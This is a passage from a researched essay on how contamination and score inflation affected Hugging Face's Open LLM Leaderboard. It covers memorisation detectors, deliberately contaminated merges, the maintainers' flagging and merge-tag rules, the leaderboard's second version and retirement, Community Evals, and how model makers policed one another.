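After the report about Nectar, Nathan Habib, who led the maintainers' work on contamination, tested the listed models and found them contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. He used software that looks for signs of memorisation by measuring the probability a model assigns to each token in the test questions. A model that has trained on a passage tends to assign its tokens unusually high probabilities.

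High confidence alone proves little, because some sentences are easy for any model to predict. The software therefore compares the tested model with a reference model that the tester assumes was not trained on the questions. If both models predict a question's wording easily, the wording is probably just ordinary, but if only the tested model does, the question was probably in its training data. The software reports the share of questions that fit this second pattern, and its developers considered training on the benchmark highly likely when that share exceeded 0.85.

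The choice of reference model changes what the test can show. Yeyito, who offered a public version of the software in *Tool*, began by comparing every model with Meta's first LLaMA. Mistral 7B, the base model behind most of the leading merges, scored 0.91 on GSM8K before any hobbyist had modified it, and most of its fine-tunes scored around 0.95. Users suggested comparing the fine-tunes with Mistral itself to find out what fine-tuning had added, but a tester can only do this if they know which base a model came from. Another user argued that testers who knew the lineages could check a handful of popular ancestors instead of every suspicious model.

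A high score could also have an innocent explanation. MetaMath's developers, whose set of math questions had been used to train ancestors of many merges, told Yeyito that they had used only GSM8K's training questions, which its creators had published for that purpose, and never the test questions. Another participant suggested that training on a task's format alone might make the test questions look familiar. Yeyito had asked people not to use the scores to accuse anyone of cheating.

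The test also missed most of the contaminated models in one experiment. *ConStat* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports results for models that its researchers deliberately contaminated. With the 0.85 threshold, the detector caught 22% of the models trained on the exact test questions, and 16% when the researchers included models trained on rephrased questions. A clean result was therefore weak evidence that a model was uncontaminated. Checks that search the training data for copied text can also miss rephrased questions. LMSYS (2023), a research group that also ran a leaderboard, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased MMLU test questions that such checks did not catch, and the model scored 85.9 on MMLU.

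Cost also limited testing. The leaderboard had not saved the token probabilities the test needs, so checking the older models would have meant running them all again. Yeyito stopped testing new models because the computing had become too expensive. Detection has remained difficult. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) found that none of the techniques tested could reliably separate contaminated mathematics questions from clean ones, though it studied traces left by pretraining, which are fainter than those left by fine-tuning.

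### Garrulus and Turdus

In January 2024, Daniel Hromada of the Berlin University of the Arts deliberately contaminated a model by training it for a few minutes on about 1,200 slightly altered questions in the style of Winogrande. He started with NeuralMarcoro14-7B, the best 7B model on 8 January according to Featherless' *NeuralMarcoro14-7B*. UDK dot AI's *UDKai_Garrulus* describes the result as "intentionally contaminated" and reports that it was the first 7B model to average more than 75% on the leaderboard.

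What interested him was that scores on other tests had gone up as well. He explored this with a second model, Turdus, which went through the altered questions once instead of twice. Hromada (2024), in *Turdus*, compared it with its parent on the five tests other than Winogrande:

| Benchmark | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | Turdus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
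| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
| Average of the five | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

The 0.2-point rise in the average, which Hromada stressed, could easily be due to chance. The results on individual tests look more like a trade-off than a general improvement, since Turdus scored higher on three multiple-choice tests but answered about 40 fewer mathematics questions correctly.

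He asked the maintainers whether higher scores on tests he had not trained on counted as contamination. Fourrier answered in *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* that they did not. She considered training on test questions contamination, even if the questions had been rephrased, but saw a gain on an unrelated test as an interesting case of one skill helping another. By that definition, Garrulus and Turdus were contaminated on Winogrande, regardless of their ARC scores.

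Turdus's parent model, NeuralMarcoro14, may also have been contaminated. It was a fine-tune of Marcoro14-7B-slerp, a merge for which Hugging Face lists Marcoroni-7B-v3 as a parent. Turdus therefore descended from a model whose makers had trained on Nectar.

HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, asked the maintainers to mark Garrulus so that nobody would merge it by mistake. People merged both Garrulus and Turdus anyway. Featherless' *udkai/Turdus* (2024) dates Turdus to 12 January, and Featherless' *nfaheem/Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge* (2024) dates a merge containing it, which averaged 74.9, to three days later. Soon afterwards MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, checked the top of the table and concluded that every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. One was a merge of Garrulus, another a merge of that merge, and one account had published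 a series of successive merges using Turdus.

MichaelKarpe judged the models by their ancestry without testing them, although a merge that takes a small share of its weights from Turdus might keep little of what Turdus had learned about Winogrande. Yeyito's tool would not have helped, because Yeyito had switched off its Winogrande test after nearly every model scored close to zero. MichaelKarpe could trace the ancestry only because the models' authors had named the parent models, and he thanked them for it. Similarly, the maintainers knew about Garrulus because Hromada had told everyone.

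### How much the scores were inflated

Estimates of the inflation varied widely. Phil337 put the true average of go-bruins-v2.1.1 at around 66 instead of 75, which Phil337 still considered very good for a model of its size. This was one user's opinion, based on a private test that included subjective marks for stories, and it is hard to reconcile with Phil337's other figures. Phil337 doubted the model's results on ARC, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and thought that rivals scoring five or more points lower on those tests were better. Taking five points off each score would lower the average by only 2.5. A nine-point drop in the average would require each of the three scores to be inflated by 18 points.

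*ConStat* offers a more systematic estimate for the top three 7B models of 4 May 2024. It used GPT-4 Turbo to write about a thousand new questions in the style of each benchmark, then checked whether models did worse on them than their original scores predicted. All three models' GSM8K scores were about nine points too high, which would add 1.5 points to a six-test average. When *ConStat* instead compared each benchmark with an existing test of a similar skill, the gaps were larger, at over ten points on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC. That comparison is less conclusive, because tests of the same skill can differ in other ways, and several reputable models also did badly on it.

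The method measures how much a score is inflated, but not why. The researchers suggested that the cause could be selection among thousands of models, made worse by people choosing merge settings by benchmark score. But selection alone could hardly explain nine points of inflation on GSM8K, because with a standard error of 1.2 points, even the best of 1,000 independent variants would gain only about four. Part of the gap may predate merging, since the same method found about eight points of inflation in Mistral 7B, the base model from which the top 7B merges of the period generally descended.

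Some users still found these models useful. LeChuck76, who ran fantasy games with chatbots, wrote in the Nectar discussion that go-bruins-v2.1.1 was the best model they had found, better than others nearly three times its size, and asked what was supposed to be wrong with it. Another user, Slayery, preferred it for dialogue and humour. Fourrier compared contamination to memorising the answers to a particular mathematics test, and agreed that it might not matter to someone who wanted fantasy dialogue.

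Phil337 also partly agreed. The older leading models each failed badly at something, such as storytelling or long conversations, while many merges had no such weakness. But the merges had lost some of their parent models' ability in logic and programming, and they got nearly all of Phil337's hardest questions wrong, whereas the much larger Mixtral got most of them right. Phil337 complained that these merges were pushing stronger models far down the leaderboard. This mattered little to people choosing a model for conversation, but it mattered more to anyone who used the ranking to judge reasoning ability and to the makers of the displaced models.

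### Large companies did the same on Chatbot Arena

Like hobbyists, some companies submitted the best of many tries. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a ranking that LMSYS started in 2023. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers found that a few companies could enter several versions of a model under false names, see each one's score and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

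To see how much a company could gain by entering several versions of a model and publishing the best one, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company could move up several places by publishing the luckier copy. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated entering many versions, but they report the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

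Developers could train models specifically for the Arena too. When Singh and colleagues drew 70% of a model's fine-tuning data from the Arena, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they acknowledged this. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives, because it only compares two scores for the same model.

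The companies had large research staffs and far more money than the hobbyists, and they still did what the ranking rewarded. It was also harder for outsiders to see what the companies were doing. Anyone could read a merge's model card and follow its parents back to Nectar, but Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of Arena contests and work out which company was behind each unnamed model to count Meta's private versions.

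## How Hugging Face changed the rules of the leaderboard

From late 2023 the leaderboard's maintainers, Clémentine Fourrier and Nathan Habib, flagged individual models, then labelled merges, then hid merges from the default view. In June 2024 they replaced all the tests. Most of their rules depended on what authors disclosed about their models. But a model disclosed as a merge got less attention, so the rules also gave authors a reason to disclose less.

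### Flags for contaminated models

Flagging a model removed it from the leaderboard's default view but left it on the Hub, where anyone could still download and merge it. The list of flags was part of the leaderboard's code, and Habib added a name to it by hand in *flag model*. Each entry linked to the discussion about the model. One entry was for Trong-Hieu Nguyen-Mau's merge, the best 7B model on 12 December 2023.

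In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked for a public list of contaminated models to exclude when analysing the leaderboard's results. A maintainer pointed to the list in the code but ruled out automatic flagging, because people could use it against a competitor. Instead, anyone who suspected a model opened a discussion titled "[FLAG]" with the model's name and explained the problem, and the maintainers looked into it.

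This gave authors some protection from malicious reports, but it was slow. In the discussion that MichaelKarpe opened about Garrulus and Turdus, another user wrote that they had reported Turdus two days earlier and nothing had happened. A maintainer had asked them to report the related models too, but they couldn't because the Hub allowed new users only one post a day.

People merged a leading model almost as soon as it appeared, so two days was a long time. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj complained that Marcoroni-7B-v3 had not been flagged while people used it in merge after merge. The model then disappeared from the Hub, still unflagged, but models merged from it stayed in the ranking. Fourrier replied that the maintainers didn't usually flag deleted models, since these no longer appeared on the leaderboard. She added that they had to check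 every reported model individually, which delayed their other work. Not flagging deleted models is reasonable for a table of scores, but a deleted model's weights remain in its merges, and outsiders can no longer download the original to test it.

A model maker called fblgit argued in the same discussion that flagging could never solve the problem. fblgit thought that anyone who flagged Intel's neural-chat model over suspected mathematics contamination would have to flag the whole top 50 of 7B models, and that it would be better to replace GSM8K. fblgit had a stake in the matter, since the maintainers had already flagged one of fblgit's models. But Maxime Labonne, who wanted them to flag his contaminated merges as well, agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad tests. Hugging Face dropped both about five months later.

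### A voluntary tag instead of a separate ranking

Some users objected to merges even when nobody suspected contamination. In December 2023, a user named ajibawa-2023 described in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* working hard to fine-tune a model, only for someone else to merge it with others and take a place at the very top. The user had nothing against merging but wanted merges to have their own leaderboard.

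The maintainers declined because some merges were good models that deserved a place in the main ranking. It would also have been hard to decide what belonged in the second one, since, as the user brucethemoose pointed out, people were fine-tuning merges and other people's fine-tunes. The maintainers offered a category for merges instead, but admitted they would "still rely on user good faith" for the labels.

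The label was a "merge" tag in the model's metadata, the machine-readable part of its model card. A Hugging Face colleague, davanstrien, added it to many models, and anyone could propose adding it to someone else's model through a pull request, a suggested edit that the owner can accept or reject. Leaderboard visitors could then display which models were merges but couldn't yet filter them out.

Phil337, the user who ran private tests on many of these models, had asked Hugging Face to remove unlabelled merges, warn their authors and temporarily block their uploads, for longer with each offence. brucethemoose doubted that most people would label anything, since many barely wrote a model card. When Fourrier closed the discussion, Phil337 thanked the staff but predicted that a voluntary tag would make no real difference and that they would soon have to be stricter.

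Hugging Face's *Commit History*, a log of changes to the leaderboard's code, lists a merge check that Fourrier described as "super slow", followed by a checkbox for showing merges. Two changes later, she began flagging merges that lacked the merge tag.

### Flags for missing tags

A volunteer helped Fourrier find the untagged merges. adamo1139, in *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, set out what counted as one:

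- A model that combined the weights of several others needed the tag.
- So did any fine-tune of a merge, even if somebody else had done the merging.
- So did a mixture of experts if at least one expert was a merge.
- A model built by rearranging the weights of a single model did not.

adamo1139's first list had 13 models. Only four were themselves merges, and the other nine were fine-tunes with a merge somewhere in their ancestry. Five of the 13 descended from Marcoroni-7B-v3. The tag therefore told visitors about a model's lineage more than about what its author had done, and people who had never used mergekit could find their models on the list.

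The change also made the flag ambiguous, because a flag that had meant a suspect score could now mean a missing word in the metadata. The maintainers also flagged some models by mistake, including SUS-Chat-34B, which its developers said they had fine-tuned directly from the base model Yi-34B. According to adamo1139, the maintainers also flagged Mistral AI's own Mixtral Instruct and two of adamo1139's fine-tunes, and at first they had no way to undo a mistaken flag.

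In *False Flagging*, Walmart-the-bag protested that Misted-7b could not have carried the tag because the model predated it. A maintainer replied that the model card plainly described a SLERP merge and offered to remove the flag once Walmart-the-bag corrected the metadata. The case was easy to settle because Walmart-the-bag had published the full recipe, and a merge with no published details would have been much harder to detect.

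adamo1139 soon noticed authors doing exactly that. One account's model cards were templates with no information in them. The maker of another high-scoring model, WestLake-7B-v2, dismissed questions about its training data by calling the method proprietary. adamo1139 suspected that both were hiding contamination or merging, but had no proof. Fourrier answered that the leaderboard already rejected models whose cards were too short or lacked certain metadata, and that she had found no good way to demand more. In her view, large developers had set a bad example: they were sharing less and less about their models, so hobbyists felt they didn't have to share much either.

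### Hiding merges by default

By early 2024, the leaderboard also hid tagged merges by default. In the discussion *Merge tags for MoE models*, a user complained that the top three models were mixtures of experts that people had assembled without any training. A maintainer replied that the leaderboard now had two filters. The first hid merges and "moerges" (mixtures assembled from finished models) unless a visitor chose to see them, but it worked only if a model's metadata was correct. The second let visitors hide properly trained mixtures, such as Mixtral.

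gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, objected. gate369's merges had reached first place several times, but few people saw them there because gate369 had tagged them honestly. The setting that hid merges also sat beside the ones for flagged and deleted models, which made merging look like a kind of misconduct. Another user asked adamo1139 whether merges were something to be ashamed of.

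Fourrier gave gate369 two reasons for hiding merges. The first was that nobody could reconstruct a merge's lineage. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model knows which base they used and what data they added, but a merge might combine merges of merges, some deleted, so its author could easily include contaminated data without knowing. The second was that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, a model's test scores often "do not translate well to actual use". She had said in adamo1139's thread that the filter was also a response to abuse, and that most visitors wanted a model whose data and licence they could trace.

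As an example, Phil337 told gate369 that Einstein v4, a fine-tune of Mistral 7B, scored 66.7 but seemed about as good as merges scoring around 76. Phil337's favourite model was still a merge, trinity-v1. gate369 accepted the argument and concluded that people needed to be more careful about which models they merged.

Fourrier's point about lineage is the stronger of the two. Her point about scores fits the inflation that *ConStat* found in the leading 7B models, but contamination wasn't limited to merges. Zephyr, an ordinary fine-tune trained on data that contained TruthfulQA questions, could stay visible while a merge of clean models was hidden. Merges without the tag also stayed visible unless the maintainers caught them, and they now had fewer visible rivals.

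Hugging Face kept the policy after replacing the first set of tests. It still warned in the second version's FAQ that merges could get better test results that "do not always apply for real-world situations".

### Recording the lineage

Fourrier thought better metadata would eventually make most flags unnecessary. In the discussion about a separate ranking, the maintainers had suggested numbering models by their distance from a pretrained base, with 0 for the base, 1 for a fine-tune or merge of it, 2 for the next step, and so on. This would have replaced a yes-or-no label with the information people wanted. But she told rishiraj that the leaderboard could require a model card and a licence but had no good way to make authors name their parent models or training data.

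The second version recorded some of this. A copy of its results on Hugging Face lists each model's base and has a "Generation" column with values from 0 to 10. These records were complete only if people had declared their models' full lineages.

Mislabelling also continued. In late 2024, fblgit reported in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that some authors called their models "merged" in the model cards but marked them as not merged when submitting them. One example was Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-32b, and there were supposedly more in the top 50. fblgit wanted the maintainers to either enforce the label or abolish it, because running a script on two downloaded models was very different from a full training run. A maintainer agreed and offered to flag any examples. fblgit, who had compared flagging contaminated models to the Salem witch trials in January, then hesitated. Since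 this model wasn't contaminated, a flag seemed to fblgit the wrong penalty, and correcting the label would be enough.

Users also asked authors directly to tag their merges. In *Add merge tag*, ThiloteE told one author that filtering out untagged merges by hand was annoying. The author replied that the tags had been there and that they had no idea what had happened to them.

### The second version

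In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks. The company gave three reasons: the best models had caught up with humans on several of the tests, some tests contained errors, and some models had trained on the questions or on very similar ones. It named GSM8K and TruthfulQA as the worst cases of contamination, because both had found their way into fine-tuning datasets. These were the replacements:

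| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning, with ten possible answers instead of MMLU's four |
| GPQA | Science questions written by experts with doctorates |
| MuSR | Reasoning about texts of around 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems from high-school mathematics competitions |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions about format, such as including a given keyword |
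| BBH | 23 difficult tasks, including arithmetic, logic and spotting sarcasm |

Hugging Face also changed how it calculated the average. On a test with two possible answers, a model that guesses gets about 50%, so a raw score of 50 shows no ability at all. The new method rescaled each test so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect score earned 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

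Scores below chance counted as 0. Hugging Face illustrated the effect with two imaginary models, one test with written answers and one with two options per question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Written test, raw | 0 | 10 |
| Two-option test, raw | 52 | 40 |
| **Raw average** | **26** | **25** |
| Written test, normalised | 0 | 10 |
| Two-option test, normalised | 4 | 0 |
| **Normalised average** | **2** | **5** |

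Model A leads on the raw average only because it guessed a little better. Normalising puts B ahead because B could solve some of the written problems. The announcement gives slightly different normalised scores for the two-option test, but the order is the same. The result depends on treating scores below chance as 0. Otherwise, B's raw score of 40 would become −20 and put B behind again.

The new tests and the new average changed the rankings. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The hosts of Latent Space thought the big moves most likely happened because the models had overfitted the old tests or trained on them. Five of the old top ten kept a fairly stable rank, and four of those were chat models from large companies or well-funded startups.

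To handle the flood of submissions, Hugging Face also changed the order in which it tested models. It had previously tested them in order of arrival, and some users submitted many variants at once. Under the new system, logged-in users voted for the models they wanted tested, and those with the most votes went first. This made it harder to test dozens of near-identical merges on Hugging Face's hardware and keep the one that scored highest by luck. People with their own hardware could still do this, because the testing software was free.

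The company also introduced "maintainer's choice", a list of trusted model providers chosen by staff and users. It explained that some leading models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging, which it called fascinating, but that many of the models it had tested had few users. Visitors could now choose to see only models from the listed providers, which included large companies such as Google, collectives such as EleutherAI and some individual users. Unlike flags, which depended on someone noticing a bad model, the list depended on the maker's reputation, so it did not help unknown makers who had used the leaderboard to get noticed.

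Fourrier told Latent Space that GPQA, one of the new tests, would probably become contaminated at some point, even though people had to log in and accept conditions to see the questions. That step was mainly meant to keep out bots that copy text from the web. Hobbyists weren't the only ones tempted by test answers. She recalled that institutions from certain countries, which she didn't name, had asked for the hidden answers to another benchmark she had worked on.

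Merges soon did well on the new, harder tests too. On 22 January 2025, sometimesanotion announced that Lamarck-14B-v0.7, made with custom tools built around mergekit, had the highest average of any 14-billion-parameter model, 41.22, and ranked eighth among all models of up to 70 billion. When the second version of the leaderboard opened, the leading model had scored 43.02 with 72 billion parameters, about five times as many. Base models had improved in the meantime, so merging was not the only reason a much smaller model could come so close.

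The scoring was still unreliable. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions after finding that the software had rejected correct mathematics answers because of their formatting, according to the essay *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points. That adds almost 0.8 points to a six-test average, which is nearly as much as trinity-v1's whole lead over its parent. Some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

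### Why the leaderboard closed

On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw of Hugging Face announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". In the same post, burtenshaw argued that many leaderboards run by different groups would be more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs", and recommended several, starting with Chatbot Arena. The post didn't mention merges, contamination or cost.

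This was a change of plan. Nine months earlier, Fourrier had told Latent Space that she was already working on a third version, because models improved so fast that any set of tests would need replacing. She had also described the leaderboard as a gift to the community that earned the company nothing. The constant renewal or the expense could have contributed to the decision, but burtenshaw mentioned neither in the post.

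Hobbyists had mixed feelings. One replied angrily that the recommended leaderboards covered only the big providers' models, leaving independent developers nowhere to compete. The same person claimed that their own model was the top Mistral 7B model but had never appeared on the lists of best models, which they suspected were for friends. Quazim0t0 thanked the team, remembered reaching 112th place, and said the leaderboard had given them "a lot of incentive and information to make better models". This comment is direct evidence that the ranking motivated at least one hobbyist, though "better" could mean anything from more useful to higher-scoring.

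### Community Evals

Hugging Face began ranking models again on 4 February 2026, with a system that left most of the testing to others. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), each model's scores are stored in small files alongside its weights. Anyone can add a score to anyone's model through a pull request, with a link to the evidence. Each benchmark's page on the Hub collects the scores and ranks the models.

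The new system fixes several of the old leaderboard's practical problems. No single company has to pay for every test. The people who run a benchmark can hide a model whose results they dispute, so two maintainers no longer have to judge every complaint. The Hub keeps a history of who added or changed each score. A "verified" badge shows that someone ran the test on Hugging Face's service with standard software. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reported few early reactions, most of them positive.

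Hugging Face admitted that the verification system would not stop contamination, where people train models on test questions. A verified score shows that a model gave the scored answers, but the model may have memorised them. The system's documentation, *Evaluation Results*, lists GSM8K among its example benchmarks, two years after contamination helped push it off the old leaderboard.

Selective reporting may have become easier. The old leaderboard published whatever score a submitted model got, but under Community Evals a model's author can remove a score proposed by someone else by closing the pull request. The documentation describes this as a way to handle disputes but doesn't require the author to show that the score is wrong.

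Benchmark pages also show only base models unless their maintainers change the setting, so most fine-tunes and merges are again hidden by default. This is less harsh on merges than the old filter was, because it groups them with ordinary fine-tunes instead of flagged models. But if the Hub identifies base models by checking whether an author has declared any parent models, someone could still get a merge into the default view by not declaring its parents.

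### No rule about harmful outputs

None of these rules concerned harmful outputs. The maintainers flagged models for contaminated scores and missing labels. The Hub had a separate content policy, but the leaderboard's documentation listed no safety requirements for entry.

The second version's tests did not measure safety either. IFEval was the leaderboard's first test to have models write replies to everyday requests, but it checked only whether the replies followed formatting instructions, not what they said. Fourrier came closest to proposing a safety test when she told Latent Space that she wanted the third version to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. She worried about chatbots trapping people in "thought bubbles". The leaderboard closed before there was a third version.

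Refusals came up once in the debate over merges. A user in ajibawa-2023's thread listed the benefits of recording every model's parents, one of which was that visitors could look up all the descendants of dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b "if they want an uncensored model".

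## How model makers policed one another

People who made or tested models did much of the checking on the leaderboard. They read model cards, identified the parent models and asked the maintainers to flag anything that looked wrong. They also wrote to authors on the models' pages. But they couldn't impose penalties. In *Delete broken model result and re-submit*, Dampfinchen tried to get a faulty result removed, but the maintainers refused because the model belonged to someone else.

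### Tracing a model's parents

In December 2023, a user called HDiffusion apparently compiled the list of ten suspect models in the Nectar discussion, since Habib thanked HDiffusion for the work. Each entry included a reason, usually that one of the model's parents had been trained on Nectar. HDiffusion relied on memory for two models that no longer had pages.

Some model makers conceded immediately. Fredithefish had merged one of the listed models with another and asked how to withdraw the result before it appeared in the ranking. Maxime Labonne said in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* that he was embarrassed to have accidentally spread contaminated models and was rebuilding his merges from cleaner parent models. In *Ethical issue(s)*, Yhyu13 wanted a merge retested after its owners had removed some of the contaminated parents.

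CultriX contested the charge in the discussion about MistralTrix-v1. kno10 had first blamed an Intel dataset, but dropped that claim after checking CultriX's published training code and finding that the dataset hadn't been used. kno10 then pointed to the model's parents, which the maintainers had already flagged. CultriX followed the link for those flags, found no mention of either parent and objected to a "guilty until proven innocent" approach. Fourrier answered that she hadn't flagged MistralTrix, and that the default view left it out only because it was a merge. After kno10 set out the whole chain of parents, CultriX accepted the reasoning and called the earlier remark uncalled for.

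Another dispute began in June, when fblgit (2024), in *FLAG*, ran the contamination detector on two versions of a model from the company Saltlux, using the older one as the reference. The newer version scored 0.29 on GSM8K, which fblgit took to mean 29% more contamination. Saltlux did not reply for over a week, so the maintainers flagged the model. They later reversed the flag.

Saltlux's developers then appealed. They had made the newer version from a different base, and when they repeated the test with that base as the reference, they got 0.34, far below the detector's threshold of 0.85. They also said the mathematics score had risen because they had trained the model to use fewer colons, since the leaderboard's software cut off a written answer at the first one. A maintainer found this convincing and removed the flag, though fblgit still disagreed. The low score didn't prove the model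 was clean, since the same detector had missed most of the deliberately contaminated models in the *ConStat* experiment.

### A hidden parent

Tracing a model's origins was harder when its model card was wrong. In 2023, a user complained in *Ethical Issues* that the account AIDC-ai-business described its early Marcoroni models as fine-tunes of Llama 2, when it had started from other people's fine-tunes. The best evidence came from TheBloke, who uploaded copies of models compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. A settings file in TheBloke's copy of the 13-billion-parameter Marcoroni pointed to a different parent, a model from the Open-Orca group.

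Another user noticed that the original model's page was newer than the page for TheBloke's copy. The owners had apparently deleted the model and uploaded it again, which erased the history of their edits. They blamed Hugging Face's servers for the discrepancy. The maintainers investigated and flagged the model because its owners had tried to hide its parent model and deleted other people's comments.

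The dispute became personal when SussForcedCommentEdits, in *Ethical issue(s)*, called the account's owner a con artist and speculated about narcissism, while admitting that the evidence fell short of proof. Some of that evidence was still useful, such as the fact that the owner had renamed a complaint about the models from an ethical issue to "just a bug", and then to a "config issue".

The account kept its bad reputation, but people still used its models. In January 2024, rishiraj cited the incident as background when he questioned Marcoroni-7B-v3, which was by then a parent of several leading merges. The people who made those merges had either not heard about the earlier flag or decided that the score mattered more.

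### Requests on a model's own page

Users also posted complaints on the pages of individual models, where anyone considering a download could read the exchange. In *Please add merge tag*, ThiloteE asked an author to label a merge and said that leaving it unlabelled was "degrading the leaderboard". One author received the same message on two models and replied in capitals both times. On one page, the author wrote that the model already had the tag and asked why the message linked to a discussion the author had started. On the other, the author wrote that the tag was there three times and that the error must be Hugging Face's. The sender apologised both times and reported the problem to the maintainers, since the leaderboard was apparently ignoring correctly added tags.

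Other requests went more smoothly. moreh-sungmin proposed adding the tag to one of kodonho's models and warned that the maintainers might otherwise flag it. kodonho accepted the edit with thanks. But Stark2008's proposal to fill in a model's missing parent, *Base model metadata*, was still waiting for the owner's approval when the Hub's page was archived.

Warnings about contamination were harder for readers to judge. In *Warning DPO merges are contaminated with test data from benchmarks*, mishaml77 told visitors not to trust a model because its parent models were dubious. Someone asked how to tell which models were contaminated, but mishaml77 does not appear to have answered.

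### Reputation and credit

A high rank brought a model downloads, and when others used it as a parent for a merge, its maker's name appeared on their model cards. Teaching also made makers better known. A participant in rishiraj's discussion pointed out that many people had learned from Labonne's course materials and were building on his models, so any contamination in his work could spread widely.

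Makers could also gain respect by admitting a problem. Another user praised Labonne for accepting that his models should be flagged. But after fblgit reported Garrulus, Hromada accused fblgit in *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* of hiding that one of fblgit's own models descended from a model trained on GSM8K, and of closing discussions when people raised it. He called this "very repulsive behaviour", especially towards newcomers. fblgit replied that its parent was an older version of that model, not the one Hromada meant.

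People who trained models complained about credit. When ajibawa-2023 objected that merges of other people's work took the top places, brucethemoose asked why nobody should build a better open model "on someone else's shoulders". ajibawa-2023 agreed that this was how the field progressed, but still wanted a separate ranking. The two positions are compatible, because a leaderboard can list merges separately while people remain free to make them.

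In the Nectar discussion, Mino24she wanted the leaderboard to show the original fine-tunes behind each merge, because their makers' "painstaking efforts" were disappearing under layers of derived models. At the time, the Hub's metadata could record the parent of an ordinary fine-tune, but Hugging Face was still working on a better way to record a merge's several parents.

adamo1139 made a more practical argument in *Flagging models with incorrect tags*. Merges were often good, but they contained no new data or training method. Someone who looked up the best model to learn how to train one would find a merge of other models, which might be merges themselves. This argument holds even if every merge names its parents and has an honest score.

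### Licence complaints

Some users objected to the licences on merges and fine-tunes. If a parent model's licence forbids commercial use, the person who merges it can't permit others to use the result commercially. In MichaelKarpe's thread, ifjeakeiq reported Turdus over its licence as well as its contamination, then noted that the author seemed to have corrected the licence. Hromada's model card for Turdus now lists a non-commercial licence. After reading the same complaint on Reddit, another model maker sent a licence correction to the company Argilla, which accepted it. These corrections required only a small edit and didn't affect a model's rank, which may be why authors made them readily.

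ifjeakeiq also asked why Hugging Face had released Zephyr under the MIT licence when its parent, Mistral 7B, used Apache 2.0. Both licences allow commercial use, so the practical difference was small, but they have different terms about notices and patents. Nobody in the thread answered the question.

### The penalty for disclosure

Peer checking worked best when authors had named their parent models. HDiffusion's list covered only models with "traceable roots". HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, reported Garrulus because its author had declared it contaminated. MichaelKarpe asked the maintainers to flag models and, in the same post, thanked their authors for being open about contamination.

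A participant in rishiraj's discussion objected that this was unfair to honest authors, because other contaminated models escaped when nobody knew what had gone into them. This gave authors a reason to disclose less, since a blank model card didn't give critics the evidence they needed. The user adamo1139 believed that some authors were already disclosing less.

Model makers who named the wrong parent model could also go unpunished. In *Questionable results for the current top models*, ammarali32 tried to reproduce the scores of the top two models. They were adapters, small files of weight changes that must be added to a base model. Using the base that their makers had named, ammarali32 got a score of 62 on TruthfulQA, compared with 79 on the leaderboard. ammarali32 concluded that a model card named the wrong base, and closed the report without asking for a flag.

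Disclosure did help authors who had nothing to hide. CultriX's published code disproved kno10's first accusation, and Saltlux got its flag removed by explaining how it had trained its model. Concealment could also backfire, as it did for the early Marcoroni models, although critics might never have proved their case without TheBloke's copy. The community needed to know which models had contaminated ancestors to stop contamination from spreading. But the penalty fell mainly on authors who disclosed such an ancestor, including those who hadn't known about the contamination.

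Nobody can tell from these threads how often concealment worked, because they include only the hidden parent models that someone found. Several users suggested requiring model makers to declare a model's parents before submitting it. That would have removed the advantage of leaving a model card blank, but makers could still have lied.

### The ranking as a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified conditions that the long-lasting systems had in common. Four of them are especially relevant to the leaderboard:

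- Clear membership: everyone knows who may use the resource.
- Monitoring: users, or people accountable to them, watch for rule-breaking.
- Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Cheap dispute resolution: users can settle conflicts quickly and at low cost.

The makers all relied on the ranking's credibility. A maker who submitted a contaminated model got attention but made everyone else's scores a little harder to trust.

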